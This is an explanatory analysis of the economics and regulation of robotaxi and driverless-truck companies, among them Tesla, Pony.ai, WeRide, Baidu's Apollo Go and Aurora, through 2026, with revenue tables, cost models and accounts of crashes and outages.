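These incentives differ from those at Cruise or Uber. If Tesla kept a monitor in each of its 420 Texas vehicles for 20 hours a day and paid $30 an hour, the wages would come to about $92 million a year, which it could easily afford. The July fall in its market value was about 1,500 times that amount. Convincing investors that it can operate without monitors is therefore a much stronger reason for Tesla to remove them now than saving wages is.

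In October 2025, Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would operate without safety monitors in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. The first driverless rides began around that time, but in only a few cars. Most of the fleet took much longer. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.

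Musk gave a commercial reason for caution as well as a moral one, telling investors in July that an injury to even one person would make headlines worldwide and bring an immediate response from regulators. Cruise's closure shows that this fear is reasonable. Musk described the remaining work as a "march of nines", in which each step, such as from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability, takes further effort, and said nothing else really limited growth. Taneja added that Tesla wanted to solve operational problems while the fleet was small.

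A small service area also limits the risk, since Tesla can choose streets its cars handle well. Reuters found that outside Austin, Tesla often served only outlying areas. On the July call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked why Tesla kept adding cities rather than filling one first, when it seemed to have only dozens of cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered that the company wanted to prove that its software worked in many places with little extra effort.

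Opening in a new city with a handful of cars is a sensible test of a general self-driving system. But it also gives Tesla something to announce at little cost, and the number of cities then makes the business look larger than it is. The seven metropolitan areas Tesla listed in July have about 36 million inhabitants, roughly a tenth of the US population, but its cars served only parts of them.

### What Tesla discloses about crashes

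Elluswamy told investors that the driverless cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", and that the only reports involved other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. That distance is too short to show much about safety, and two million miles would be better evidence. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about one reported crash every 530,000 miles, so they would have an almost even chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

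Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. In 2025 Tesla did this with its descriptions of the Austin crashes, while Waymo generally published descriptions of its crashes. Without Tesla's descriptions, outsiders cannot tell whether a Tesla caused a crash or was standing still, and they have to rely on Elluswamy's account.

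Much of Tesla's value depends on confidence in its software, so it has an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing details private. It may also want to protect technical details from competitors, but that explanation is less convincing because Waymo competes in the same market and discloses more.

### Selling Cybercabs to fleet buyers

Tesla invites commercial buyers to apply for Cybercabs, but by early September it had announced neither a price nor delivery dates. In October 2026 Moravy said Tesla hoped to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of the year. Every Cybercab built so far had gone to Tesla's own fleet, and Musk said Tesla would keep most of them. Dow asked what private customers would do with a car without a steering wheel when they cannot yet get driverless software for it.

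The plan raises an old objection to Tesla's promises, which is that Tesla should keep its robotaxis rather than sell them if they earn as much as Musk has said. For example, a Cybercab that costs $30,000 to build, lasts five years and has a contribution margin of $20,000 a year would earn $100,000 over its life, while selling it for $35,000 would earn Tesla $5,000.

The usual argument for selling the cars is that outside capital lets the fleet grow faster. Tesla could sell each Cybercab near cost and charge the buyer for the software, much as Aurora plans to do with trucks. At $10,000 a year, the software would earn Tesla $50,000 per car over five years without tying up Tesla's capital. Tesla would earn more this way than by keeping the cars if buyers' money made the fleet more than twice as large.

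That reply is sound in principle but doesn't fit Tesla's position in 2026. Its Texas factory has the capacity to build about 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3.75 billion. Tesla has 12 times that in cash, although it also needs cash for depots, robots and chip factories. If Musk is right that reliability is the only real limit on growth, extra capital will not speed up growth until the software improves.

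Tesla could have other reasons to sell the cars. Local operators may be better at cleaning and charging them, and a buyer would bear the loss if there were too few passengers. If the terms of sale gave Tesla a share of each fare, that would suggest it expects the cars to be profitable and wants other people's money to build more of them. A low fixed price with no further payments would suggest that it doubts the profits or wants revenue quickly.

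### Zoox and the limit of 2,500 vehicles

Car makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. A vehicle that does not comply needs an exemption from NHTSA, which is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, the same limit that hindered Ford's car without pedals.

Zoox, a robotaxi developer that Amazon bought in 2020, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. The company self-certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA investigated. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations, and Zoox then gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to run a limited commercial service, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

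The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year hardly affects a company that is just starting, but it prevents Zoox from building a large business on the exemption alone. If its vehicles last five years, its fleet can never exceed 12,500. At a contribution margin of $20,000 per vehicle a year, that fleet would cover $250 million of annual fixed costs.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it instead of asking for an exemption, so the cap does not currently limit Tesla. On the day the service started, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla's shares fell by about 6% the next day, though its news about the Cybercab also disappointed investors.

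A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One concerned a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Others covered mirrors and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30 but marked its entire response confidential.

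If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla may need an exemption, which would be limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, or 2% of the Cybercab line's yearly capacity. The agency has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive. That change could solve the problem for later Cybercabs, but it would not necessarily settle whether the first ones were legal when Tesla certified them.

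Only 45 Cybercabs were registered at launch, so Tesla could have started well within the cap. It instead certified the car itself, which let it avoid waiting for NHTSA's approval and keep its plan for mass production open, but it now risks having to take the cars off the road.

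## 2022 to 2026: Chinese robotaxi companies and the partners who buy the cars

Tesla hopes to sell Cybercabs to fleet owners, as the Chinese developer Pony.ai already does with its robotaxis. Its rival WeRide also relies on partners abroad to pay for cars, while Baidu supports its own service, Apollo Go, the largest in China. Because Chinese drivers' wages are low, the three companies have looked for cheaper cars and for foreign cities with higher fares.

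### Freight and engineering before fares

The day before a large reorganisation in 2022, Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, emailed all staff that the company's first goal was to survive, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Investors were pulling out of self-driving companies at the time, and robotaxis brought in only 13% of Pony.ai's revenue.

| Pony.ai's revenue, $ million | 2022 | 2024 | First nine months of 2026 |
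|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 9.0 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Truck freight | 22.4 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Engineering, licensing and other technology | 37.1 | 27.4 | 35.2 |
| **Total** | **68.4** | **75.0** | **115.0** |

Pony.ai still earned money from trucks and engineering contracts while its robotaxi revenue shrank. Most of the freight came through Sinotrans, a Chinese logistics group. Transport services connected with Sinotrans still supplied about a third of Pony.ai's total revenue in 2025, so losing that customer would have hurt the company badly.

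Pony.ai also tried to sell driver assistance to car makers. It started this business in 2023 and left it in the third quarter of 2024, partly because its partners' models had not reached mass production. Unlike Ford, which could put such software in its own cars, Pony.ai depended on other companies' car sales.

### The accounts for the third quarter of 2026

The next table comes from Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of providing the services and products sold.

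| Pony.ai, third quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| Truck freight | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Engineering, licensing and other technology | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| **Revenue** | **25.4** | **44.6** |
| Cost of revenue | −20.8 | −36.7 |
| **Gross profit** | **4.7** | **7.9** |
| Research and development | −60.4 | −60.1 |
| Sales and administration | −14.0 | −16.6 |
| **Operating loss** | **−69.7** | **−68.7** |
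| **Free cash flow** | **−79.6** | **−78.2** |

Revenue rose by $19.1 million in a year, but the operating loss fell by only $0.9 million. Gross profit rose by about 17 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, and higher operating expenses offset more than two-thirds of that increase.

Pony.ai's net loss was much larger, at $136.3 million, compared with $61.6 million a year earlier. The increase came from a $77.0 million fall in the value of shares or other securities that the company holds, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026), which noted that Pony.ai did not name them. Accounting rules require the company to record these holdings at market price every quarter, so a fall in price counts as a loss even if it sells nothing. Interest and other income of about $9 million slightly reduced the net loss.

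Outside shareholders in a subsidiary seem to have borne about $30 million of the fall in the value of securities, since their share of the net loss almost disappears when Pony.ai excludes such changes. The operating loss and free cash flow are better guides to the robotaxi business, because the fall used no cash.

At the end of September, Pony.ai held $1,154 million in cash and debt investments, enough for about three years and eight months at the rate it used cash in the third quarter. It had raised more than $800 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in November 2025. Raising money has since become much more expensive because its American shares fell from $14.50 at the end of 2025 to $3.70 on the day of the results. To cover a year of negative free cash flow, about $313 million, Pony.ai would have to sell enough new shares to increase its total by about a fifth at $3.70, compared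 with 5% at $14.50.

### Profitable cars in a company that loses money

Pony.ai reported that its robotaxis reached positive unit economics in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. 虎嗅网 lists what the calculation covers:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Wear on the car and its self-driving equipment | Research at headquarters |
| Charging and maintenance | Starting service in new cities |
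| Remote assistance and ground staff | Expansion abroad |
| Insurance | |

The costs counted, including wear, are reasonable for a single car. But a car can pass this test by earning one dollar more than it costs to run. When Pony.ai announced the Guangzhou result, it reported about 23 orders and 299 yuan (about $45) of net revenue per car a day. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 don't include orders, revenue or profit per car, as 凤凰网 noted.

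Pony.ai would lose money even if its robotaxis cost nothing to run. Its operating expenses come to about $307 million a year, or $111,000 for each of its 2,768 robotaxis. Its robotaxi revenue, which includes money from selling cars, was about $30,000 per car at an annual rate, based on the average fleet during the quarter.

Pony.ai earns $7.9 million a quarter in gross profit and has operating expenses of $76.6 million, so it needs 9.7 times as much gross profit to cover them. At its current gross margin of 17.8%, that would take revenue of about $430 million a quarter. Over the past year, gross profit grew by 69.5% and operating expenses by 3.1%. If both kept growing at those rates, Pony.ai would reach an operating profit in early 2031, after losing roughly another $0.9 billion. Its cash would just about last if buying cars and financing a larger business used little more of it. Few companies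 grow at nearly 70% a year for that long, so Pony.ai will probably have to raise money or cut spending before then.

The parts for Pony.ai's seventh-generation self-driving system cost 70% less than those for the previous generation. Its insurance premium per car also fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of what a taxi with a driver pays. In 2025 it was about 50%.

The insurance saving is useful evidence because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, but the amount is small. If insuring an ordinary taxi costs $3,000 a year, for example, the fall from 50% to 40% of that would save $300 per car, or about $830,000 a year across the whole fleet. That is less than 0.3% of Pony.ai's operating expenses.

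Labour could matter more. Lou Tiancheng, Pony.ai's technology chief, has said that daily operations need only three people per 100 robotaxis. It is unclear whether he counts remote assistants and engineers. Pony.ai employed 481 operations staff at the end of 2025, or 17 per 100 cars if divided by the larger fleet of September 2026. Some of those staff work on trucks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that three people do only part of the work. Even 17 is far below the 150 workers per 100 cars that Cruise employed in 2023.

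### How joint deployment works

Joint deployment, as Pony.ai calls it, lets the company expand faster than its own cash would allow. A partner buys the cars, runs the local service and finds the passengers. Pony.ai supplies the driving software, fits it to the vehicle and supports the operation. It books revenue when it delivers a car, then collects licence and operating fees while the car is in use.

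An invented example shows how selling the cars moves capital and risk. A robotaxi costs $40,000 to build and lasts five years. It earns $30,000 a year in fares and costs $15,000 a year to run, not counting wear. The developer can keep it, or sell it for $42,000 and charge the buyer a fixed licence fee of $4,000 a year.

| One car | Developer keeps it | Developer sells it | Partner that buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
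| Money tied up at the start | $40,000 | None | $42,000 |
| Revenue in the first year | $30,000 | $46,000 | $30,000 |
| Revenue in the second year | $30,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit over five years | $35,000 | $22,000 | $13,000 |
| Profit if fares are a third lower | −$15,000 | $22,000 | −$37,000 |

In a joint deployment, the developer gives up some profit in exchange for not having to pay for the fleet. If there are too few passengers, the partner loses money first. It will then stop buying cars, and it may stop paying for the software or demand a lower fee. If the fee is a share of fares, the developer's income falls immediately.

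It can also make growth look stronger than it is. A developer that sells 100 of these cars in one year has revenue of $4.6 million. If it sells none the next year, revenue falls to $0.4 million, although the fleet is just as large and busy.

Pony.ai's accounts show some of this effect. In the first nine months of 2026, product revenue rose by 124.5% and service revenue by 66.0%. Products accounted for a little over half of the revenue growth, mainly because of robotaxi deliveries. Pony.ai does not separate fares from car sales in its robotaxi revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that revenue would remain if deliveries stopped.

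However, Pony.ai's fare revenue rose by almost 400% in the third quarter from a year earlier, while its total robotaxi revenue rose by 165%. The fare increase started from a small base, but car sales cannot explain it, so Pony.ai's own service is clearly expanding alongside its sales to partners.

Partners also appear to be paying for part of the fleet already. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight's report on its second-quarter results, so it added 793 in the next three months. At about $30,500 each, the price Baidu gives for its own robotaxi, those 793 would have cost $24 million, which is more than Pony.ai's total capital spending of $17.7 million that quarter.

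The licence fees are the more valuable part of the arrangement. 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, described them as high-margin recurring revenue that Pony.ai collects throughout a car's life. If the fees raised Pony.ai's gross margin from 18% to 43%, the company could cover its operating expenses with revenue of about $178 million a quarter instead of $430 million. Repeat orders will be the best test of the arrangement, because a partner that has seen the fares from its first cars knows whether buying more would be profitable.

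### Uber as buyer and distributor

Uber provides passengers for several developers and has also begun to pay for cars. Uber and Pony.ai plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities. 杨 reported that Uber and other partners had committed to more than 4,000 vehicles in total. In its own filing, Pony.ai describes the agreements for those vehicles as still being negotiated, so they can't be counted as firm orders.

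The European service is still tiny. Customers in Zagreb can order Pony.ai's cars through Uber or the Croatian company Verne. The cars drove a little over 200,000 kilometres there between early April and the end of October 2026, a distance four busy robotaxis could cover in that time. Driverless trials with invited passengers began there in September.

Uber's largest purchase plan involves Nuro, a Californian developer that started with delivery robots and turned to licensing its software in 2024. In July 2025, Uber, Nuro and the electric car maker Lucid announced plans for at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. Lucid is to build the cars, which Uber or its fleet partners are to own, and Nuro is to supply the software. Uber also agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid and to buy a stake in Nuro.

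At an illustrative $70,000 each, 20,000 cars would cost $1.4 billion, a little over half of what Uber spent on its former self-driving unit. Uber had to pay that unit's engineers whether or not their software worked, but it can postpone buying cars if Nuro's software is late. Once Uber owns the cars, however, it bears the cost of their idle hours, a cost its human drivers bear when they use their own cars.

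Wayve, a London developer, licenses its software mainly to car makers. The software is trained on driving data and does not depend on a detailed map of each city. Nissan plans to use the software for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year. Uber invested in Wayve in 2024, and in June 2025 the two companies announced plans for a driverless trial in London.

Licensing spares Nuro and Wayve the expense of a fleet, but the income per car is low. If Nuro charged an illustrative $4,000 per car each year, all 20,000 of Uber's planned cars would bring it $80 million a year, about a quarter of Pony.ai's yearly operating expenses. Wayve could also earn that amount from 400,000 private cars at $200 each, long before any of them can drive without supervision. Nuro can also license to car makers, but its agreement with Uber depends on driverless cars.

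Uber benefits from having several suppliers, especially since Waymo reportedly plans to leave their partnership. 虎嗅网 argued that ride-hailing platforms have no reason to accept only one developer, and competition among developers should keep licence fees down. A developer with much more reliable software, or with enough customers of its own, can resist pressure to lower its fees. Pony.ai and WeRide have fewer alternatives to these platforms outside China because few passengers there know their names.

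### WeRide's income from abroad

WeRide had slightly higher revenue than Pony.ai in the third quarter of 2026 and a much higher gross margin. WeRide reported its figures in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $44.6 million | $48.0 million |
| Robotaxi revenue | $17.8 million | About $15 million |
| Gross margin | 18% | 43% |
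| Gross profit | $7.9 million | $20.6 million |
| Operating expenses | $76.6 million | $75.4 million |
| Gross profit needed to cover them | 9.7 times the present amount | 3.7 times |
| Cash and similar holdings | $1,154 million | $696 million |
| Robotaxis | 2,768 in September | Over 2,300 in October |

More than 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue came from outside China. Local partners there pay for the fleet and run most of the service, while WeRide supplies the technology and remote support. About 600 of its cars are in the Middle East, up from 400 at the end of July. WeRide says it has more driverless cars on Uber's app than any other developer outside the United States.

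WeRide attributed its higher margin to its overseas business and to the driver assistance systems it sells to car makers. Pony.ai abandoned the driver assistance market in 2024. By September 2026 WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 of these systems, so the business can work for a developer whose partners' cars sell well.

In China, WeRide's robotaxis averaged 21 rides a day each, and the company reported positive unit economics in Guangzhou for the first time. China contributed less than a tenth of its robotaxi revenue, or roughly 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) at most. At 15 yuan a ride, about 350 cars averaging 21 rides a day would bring in that much. Either most of WeRide's Chinese robotaxis are not yet in full commercial use, or the company receives very little per ride.

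WeRide reported a loss of $46.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. The reported loss was smaller because WeRide reversed expenses it had recorded for shares that departing employees forfeited. Excluding share-based pay and changes in the value of investments, the loss grew by 22%. Research spending rose by 47% to 1.45 times revenue, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026).

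WeRide's finance chief, Jennifer Li, said its cash would last more than four years, long enough for the company to support itself. But cash and similar holdings fell by 2.47 billion yuan ($368 million) in nine months, and at that rate the remaining money would last about 17 months. The fall would have been larger without an increase in short-term bank loans over the same period.

Li's estimate can be right only if WeRide uses no more than about 290 million yuan of cash a quarter. That is close to the 246 million yuan it lost in the third quarter before interest, tax and depreciation, but only about a third of the average quarterly fall in its cash. One-off investments may explain part of the difference, but investors cannot check how much because WeRide did not publish its operating cash flow for the quarter.

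### Apollo Go and the break-even in Wuhan

Apollo Go began selling driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022. Three years later, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, announced that its cars there had broken even. According to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), this meant that a car's revenue covered its direct operating costs, and companies do not all count the same costs.

Cheap cars made that possible. Baidu priced its RT6 robotaxi at 204,600 yuan (about $30,500), 60% less than the previous model. At 20 rides a day, Apollo Go's peak rate in Wuhan, the purchase price spread over five years comes to 84 cents a ride, compared with $1.92 for a $70,000 vehicle.

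Low fares in Wuhan make it hard to recover the price of the more expensive car. In 2024, Chinese media reported that a 10-kilometre ride with Apollo Go cost 4 to 16 yuan (about $0.60 to $2.40), compared with 18 to 30 yuan for a ride with a driver. The cheapest fares did not cover wear on the car. At 16 yuan, about $1.55 remained after wear for charging, cleaning, insurance and staff. Apollo Go could plausibly break even at fares near 16 yuan, but only if the cars stay busy.

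On March 31, 2026, around 100 of those cars stopped in the road. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributed the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and emergency calls from the cars failed to bring help. Police reported no injuries.

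Unlike human drivers, cars that share a computer system can all fail at the same moment, which weakens the case for very small support teams. A few workers can look after 100 cars if the cars need help at different times. But if all 100 stopped at once and three workers had to reach them, spending ten minutes on each, the last passenger would wait about five and a half hours.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. At the end of April, Bloomberg News reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter more cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Baidu's shares fell by 3.9%, and its rivals' fell by less (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). In June, officials finished drafting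 a national standard that requires cars to be able to act safely by themselves when their connection or remote assistance fails.

Because of the freeze, one company's failure was expensive for its competitors, which still had to pay their engineers. The freeze had evidently eased by autumn, when Pony.ai was adding newly permitted driverless cars in Shanghai.

Accounts of Apollo Go's return to Wuhan differ. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on August 3 that passengers could order cars in three districts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that some users completed rides while others waited a long time without getting a car, and that Apollo Go had still not published the cause of the stoppage. In November, local officials said the cars in one of those districts were undergoing road tests before a phased return to commercial service. The August restart was therefore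 partial at best, and Baidu's most successful market had not fully reopened nearly eight months after the stoppage.

Baidu has also published less about the size of its service. It reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, but for the second quarter of 2026 it gave only the number of cities and kilometres, with no total for rides (Baidu, 2026). In the third quarter, Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres and its footprint reached 30 cities (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). If 40% of those kilometres were driven without passengers and the average ride was eight kilometres, that would be about 2.5 million rides, and fewer if much of the driving was testing.

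Growth has moved to other cities. Orders for driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter, and Apollo Go doubled its fleet in Dubai, where passengers can also order through Uber. Baidu did not say how many orders it received in Shenzhen or how many cars it added there, so the increase could reflect a larger fleet rather than more orders per car.

Apollo Go's managers now aim for a positive gross margin instead of more test miles and permits. Baidu had $41.7 billion in cash and investments in June 2026, so it can afford to wait. A four-month stoppage would be harder on an independent company such as Pony.ai. If it kept using cash at its third-quarter rate, it would use about $104 million, or 9% of its cash, not counting lost fares.

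## 2016 to 2026: Driverless trucks, from stock-market forecasts to freight revenue

Pony.ai has earned more from freight than from robotaxis, and several American companies worked only on trucks from the start. In October 2016 Ottomotto, by then part of Uber, sent a truckload of beer about 120 miles down a Colorado highway while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. By the end of 2023 Starsky Robotics, Embark, Waymo and TuSimple had given up on American freight. Aurora began hauling freight without drivers in 2025 and had about $3 million in revenue that year.

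### What a truck without a driver could save

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), which the trucking industry funds, surveys hauliers' costs every year. Its 2025 survey put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile, and the driver accounted for 44% of that.

| Cost | Dollars per mile, rounded |
|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | 1.00 |
| Fuel | 0.48 |
| Payments for truck and trailer | 0.39 |
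| Repairs and tyres | 0.24 |
| Insurance | 0.10 |
| Tolls and permits | 0.05 |

American law also requires drivers to take ten hours off after at most 11 hours of driving, which is 660 miles at 60 miles per hour. The run of about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix therefore takes one driver about 27 hours, including the rest, while a driverless truck could do it in about 17. A trucking company can send two drivers who take turns, but must pay both.

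A truck that runs longer also earns more for the same purchase price. Aurora's busiest driverless truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, double the industry's average rate, according to Aurora's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). At twice the usual mileage, the truck and trailer cost of 39 cents a mile would fall to about 20 cents. The real saving is smaller because a truck that drives more wears out sooner.

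### The work at each end of the trip

Besides driving on the highway, a truck driver inspects the vehicle, checks the load, refuels and drives between the highway and the customer's warehouse. If the software handles only highways and a few roads near them, the haulier needs terminals where local drivers collect the trailers. It also has to insure the truck, which can weigh 80,000 pounds when loaded and do far more damage than a taxi.

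These costs matter because Aurora's planned subscription, at 85 cents a mile or more, would cost at most 15 cents a mile less than a driver. Suppose a haulier spends $170 per trip, paying two local drivers $35 an hour for two hours each and $30 for an inspection, and its trucks drive twice as far as before.

| Route | Driver's pay saved | Truck payments saved | Subscription | Local drivers and inspection | Net saving |
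|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Houston, 240 miles | $240 | $47 | −$204 | −$170 | −$87 |
| Fort Worth to El Paso, 600 miles | $600 | $117 | −$510 | −$170 | $37 |
| Fort Worth to Phoenix, 1,000 miles | $1,000 | $195 | −$850 | −$170 | $175 |

Even on the longest route, the haulier would lose $20 a trip if its trucks were no busier than before. A haulier with depots beside the highway could do without the local drivers, and would then save $53 on the Dallas to Houston run. The best customers for driverless trucks are therefore companies that move freight over long distances between large depots, at all hours.

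### Starsky and the investors who wanted features

Starsky Robotics, which started in San Francisco in 2015, tried to operate without terminals. Its software drove the trucks on the highway, and remote drivers steered them over a video link on local roads. In June 2019, one of its trucks drove 9.4 miles on a Florida highway with nobody aboard.

Starsky closed in early 2020 after a funding round fell through. Co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher wrote in a post-mortem, *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020), that investors rewarded new features more than safety engineering. His engineers had spent much of their time working out how the truck could fail, how often and with what consequences. That work doesn't show in a demonstration the way an automated lane change does.

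This is one founder's account of his own company's failure, and he had an obvious reason to blame investors. He also blamed timing, since by 2019 many investors had begun to doubt that machine learning would improve as fast as developers had promised. Aurora talked about safety constantly, yet investors gave it far more money.

But the complaint is plausible. Staff at Uber described similar rewards for speed, and a start-up with a year of cash left cannot drive the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

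### Shell companies and their forecasts

Starsky raised only about $20 million in total. In 2021 Embark and Aurora gained access to much more money by merging with shell companies, which are listed on a stock exchange but own only cash. A shell company sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and then has about two years to find a private business to merge with. The business gets the cash and the listing, but shareholders who dislike the deal can ask for their money back.

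The shell's founders typically get a fifth of its shares for almost nothing. Those shares become worthless if no merger takes place, so the founders have a strong reason to make the business look good.

Companies that list in the ordinary way rarely publish forecasts, because American law gives them no special protection if investors sue over a forecast that proves wrong. Lawyers thought the protection covered mergers, so a company with no sales could show investors several years of projected revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, removed the protection for shell companies in 2024.

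The mergers valued Embark at about $5.2 billion and Aurora at about $11 billion. Both companies showed investors plans in which revenue rose steeply after launch.

| Year | Promised in 2021 | Aurora's revenue | Embark's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | $83 million, from Toyota | None to speak of |
| 2022 | | $68 million, from Toyota | None to speak of |
| 2023 | Aurora's driverless trucks, late in the year | None | Sold in August |
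| 2024 | Embark's commercial service; Aurora's ride-hailing cars | None | |
| 2025 | Rapid growth at both | About $3 million | |
| 2026 | Rapid growth at both | $14 million to $16 million expected | |

Toyota paid Aurora for joint development work, and Aurora earned nothing from driverless freight until 2025. MarketBeat reported that Aurora's $1 million of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 included both driverless loads and loads hauled with a safety monitor in the truck.

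Forecasts this steep depend heavily on the launch date. Suppose a hypothetical company expects to have 100 trucks in its first full year, 1,000 in its second and 5,000 in its third, each bringing in $170,000 a year. If its first full year is 2024, its revenue in 2026 is $850 million. If it launches two years late and everything else goes to plan, its revenue in 2026 is $17 million.

Embark never made its planned launch. Its share price collapsed in 2022, and in March 2023 it laid off about 70% of its staff. Applied Intuition, which sells software to vehicle developers, then bought the company for $71 million. That was less than 1.5% of Embark's valuation two years earlier, and less than the cash it had held at the end of 2022. Investors who bought at the merger price lost nearly everything, but those who had asked for their money back at the time of the merger got about $10 a share.

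### TuSimple's crash and Waymo's exit

TuSimple, a driverless-truck developer with offices in San Diego and China, raised more than $1 billion in a conventional initial public offering in April 2021. That December, it sent a truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard.

On April 6, 2022, a TuSimple truck with two staff members in the cab swerved left across a highway in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. According to the Wall Street Journal, which obtained an internal report, the truck had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 miles per hour, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in that time. TuSimple blamed human error, because the staff had tried to switch on the self-driving system before restarting it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that, with basic safeguards, the software would have ignored a command even a fraction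 of a second old.

Former employees also told the Journal that TuSimple was taking risks in its hurry to bring driverless trucks to market. Their account resembles what Uber's staff said in 2018 and has the same weakness, which is that people who have left a company may have grievances against it.

The crash caused no serious injuries and probably wasn't the main reason TuSimple left the United States. In October 2022 the board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, after an inquiry into the company's dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up with Chinese backing. The truck maker Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple soon afterwards. TuSimple had a net loss of $472 million in 2022 on revenue of about $9 million. In December 2023 it announced that it would close its American business.

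Waymo, the best-funded developer of self-driving vehicles, stopped most of its work on trucks in July 2023 to concentrate on ride-hailing, where it already had paying passengers. This was a sensible choice for a company with one driving system and a limited number of engineers. It also meant that Waymo expected taxis to make money before freight.

### Aurora's launch and the person in the cab

Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving unit, postponed its driverless truck launch from late 2023 to the end of 2024. In October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025. According to Quartr's summary, Aurora now planned to start with one truck between Dallas and Houston, add more later, and extend service to Phoenix in 2025.

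Aurora met that date. On April 27, 2025, one of its trucks began hauling customers' freight between the two cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The Phoenix route took longer. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that by autumn Aurora had added only the stretch from Fort Worth to El Paso.

Within three weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for an observer because they contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said its software did not need one. The observer is not responsible for driving, so the trucks still count as driverless, but Aurora has to pay an observer for each truck.

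At $30 an hour and 60 miles per hour, an observer costs 50 cents a mile, or about $220,000 for all the driverless miles Aurora had covered by June 2026. That is trivial for a company of its size. But having somebody in the driver's seat weakened Aurora's demonstration to hauliers that they could save a driver's pay.

Aurora's solution was to buy trucks from International Motors instead. It planned to fit them with its second-generation equipment and run them without observers from the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). The trucks started work in late July, a few weeks late. Aurora (2026) said the new equipment should cost half as much as the old and last for a million miles.

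### Two hundred trucks and $1.2 billion

| Aurora | |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles, April 2025 to June 2026 | 440,000 |
| Driverless trucks planned for the end of 2025 | 10 |
| Driverless trucks planned for the end of 2026 | 200 |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $3 million |
| Cash used in operations, second quarter of 2026 | $225 million |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June 2026 | Nearly $1.2 billion |

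The mileage comes from *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), and the cash use from 中财网. Aurora had passed 250,000 driverless miles by January, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), so it added roughly 38,000 a month in the first half of 2026. Two trucks could cover that distance if each matched the pace of Aurora's busiest truck.

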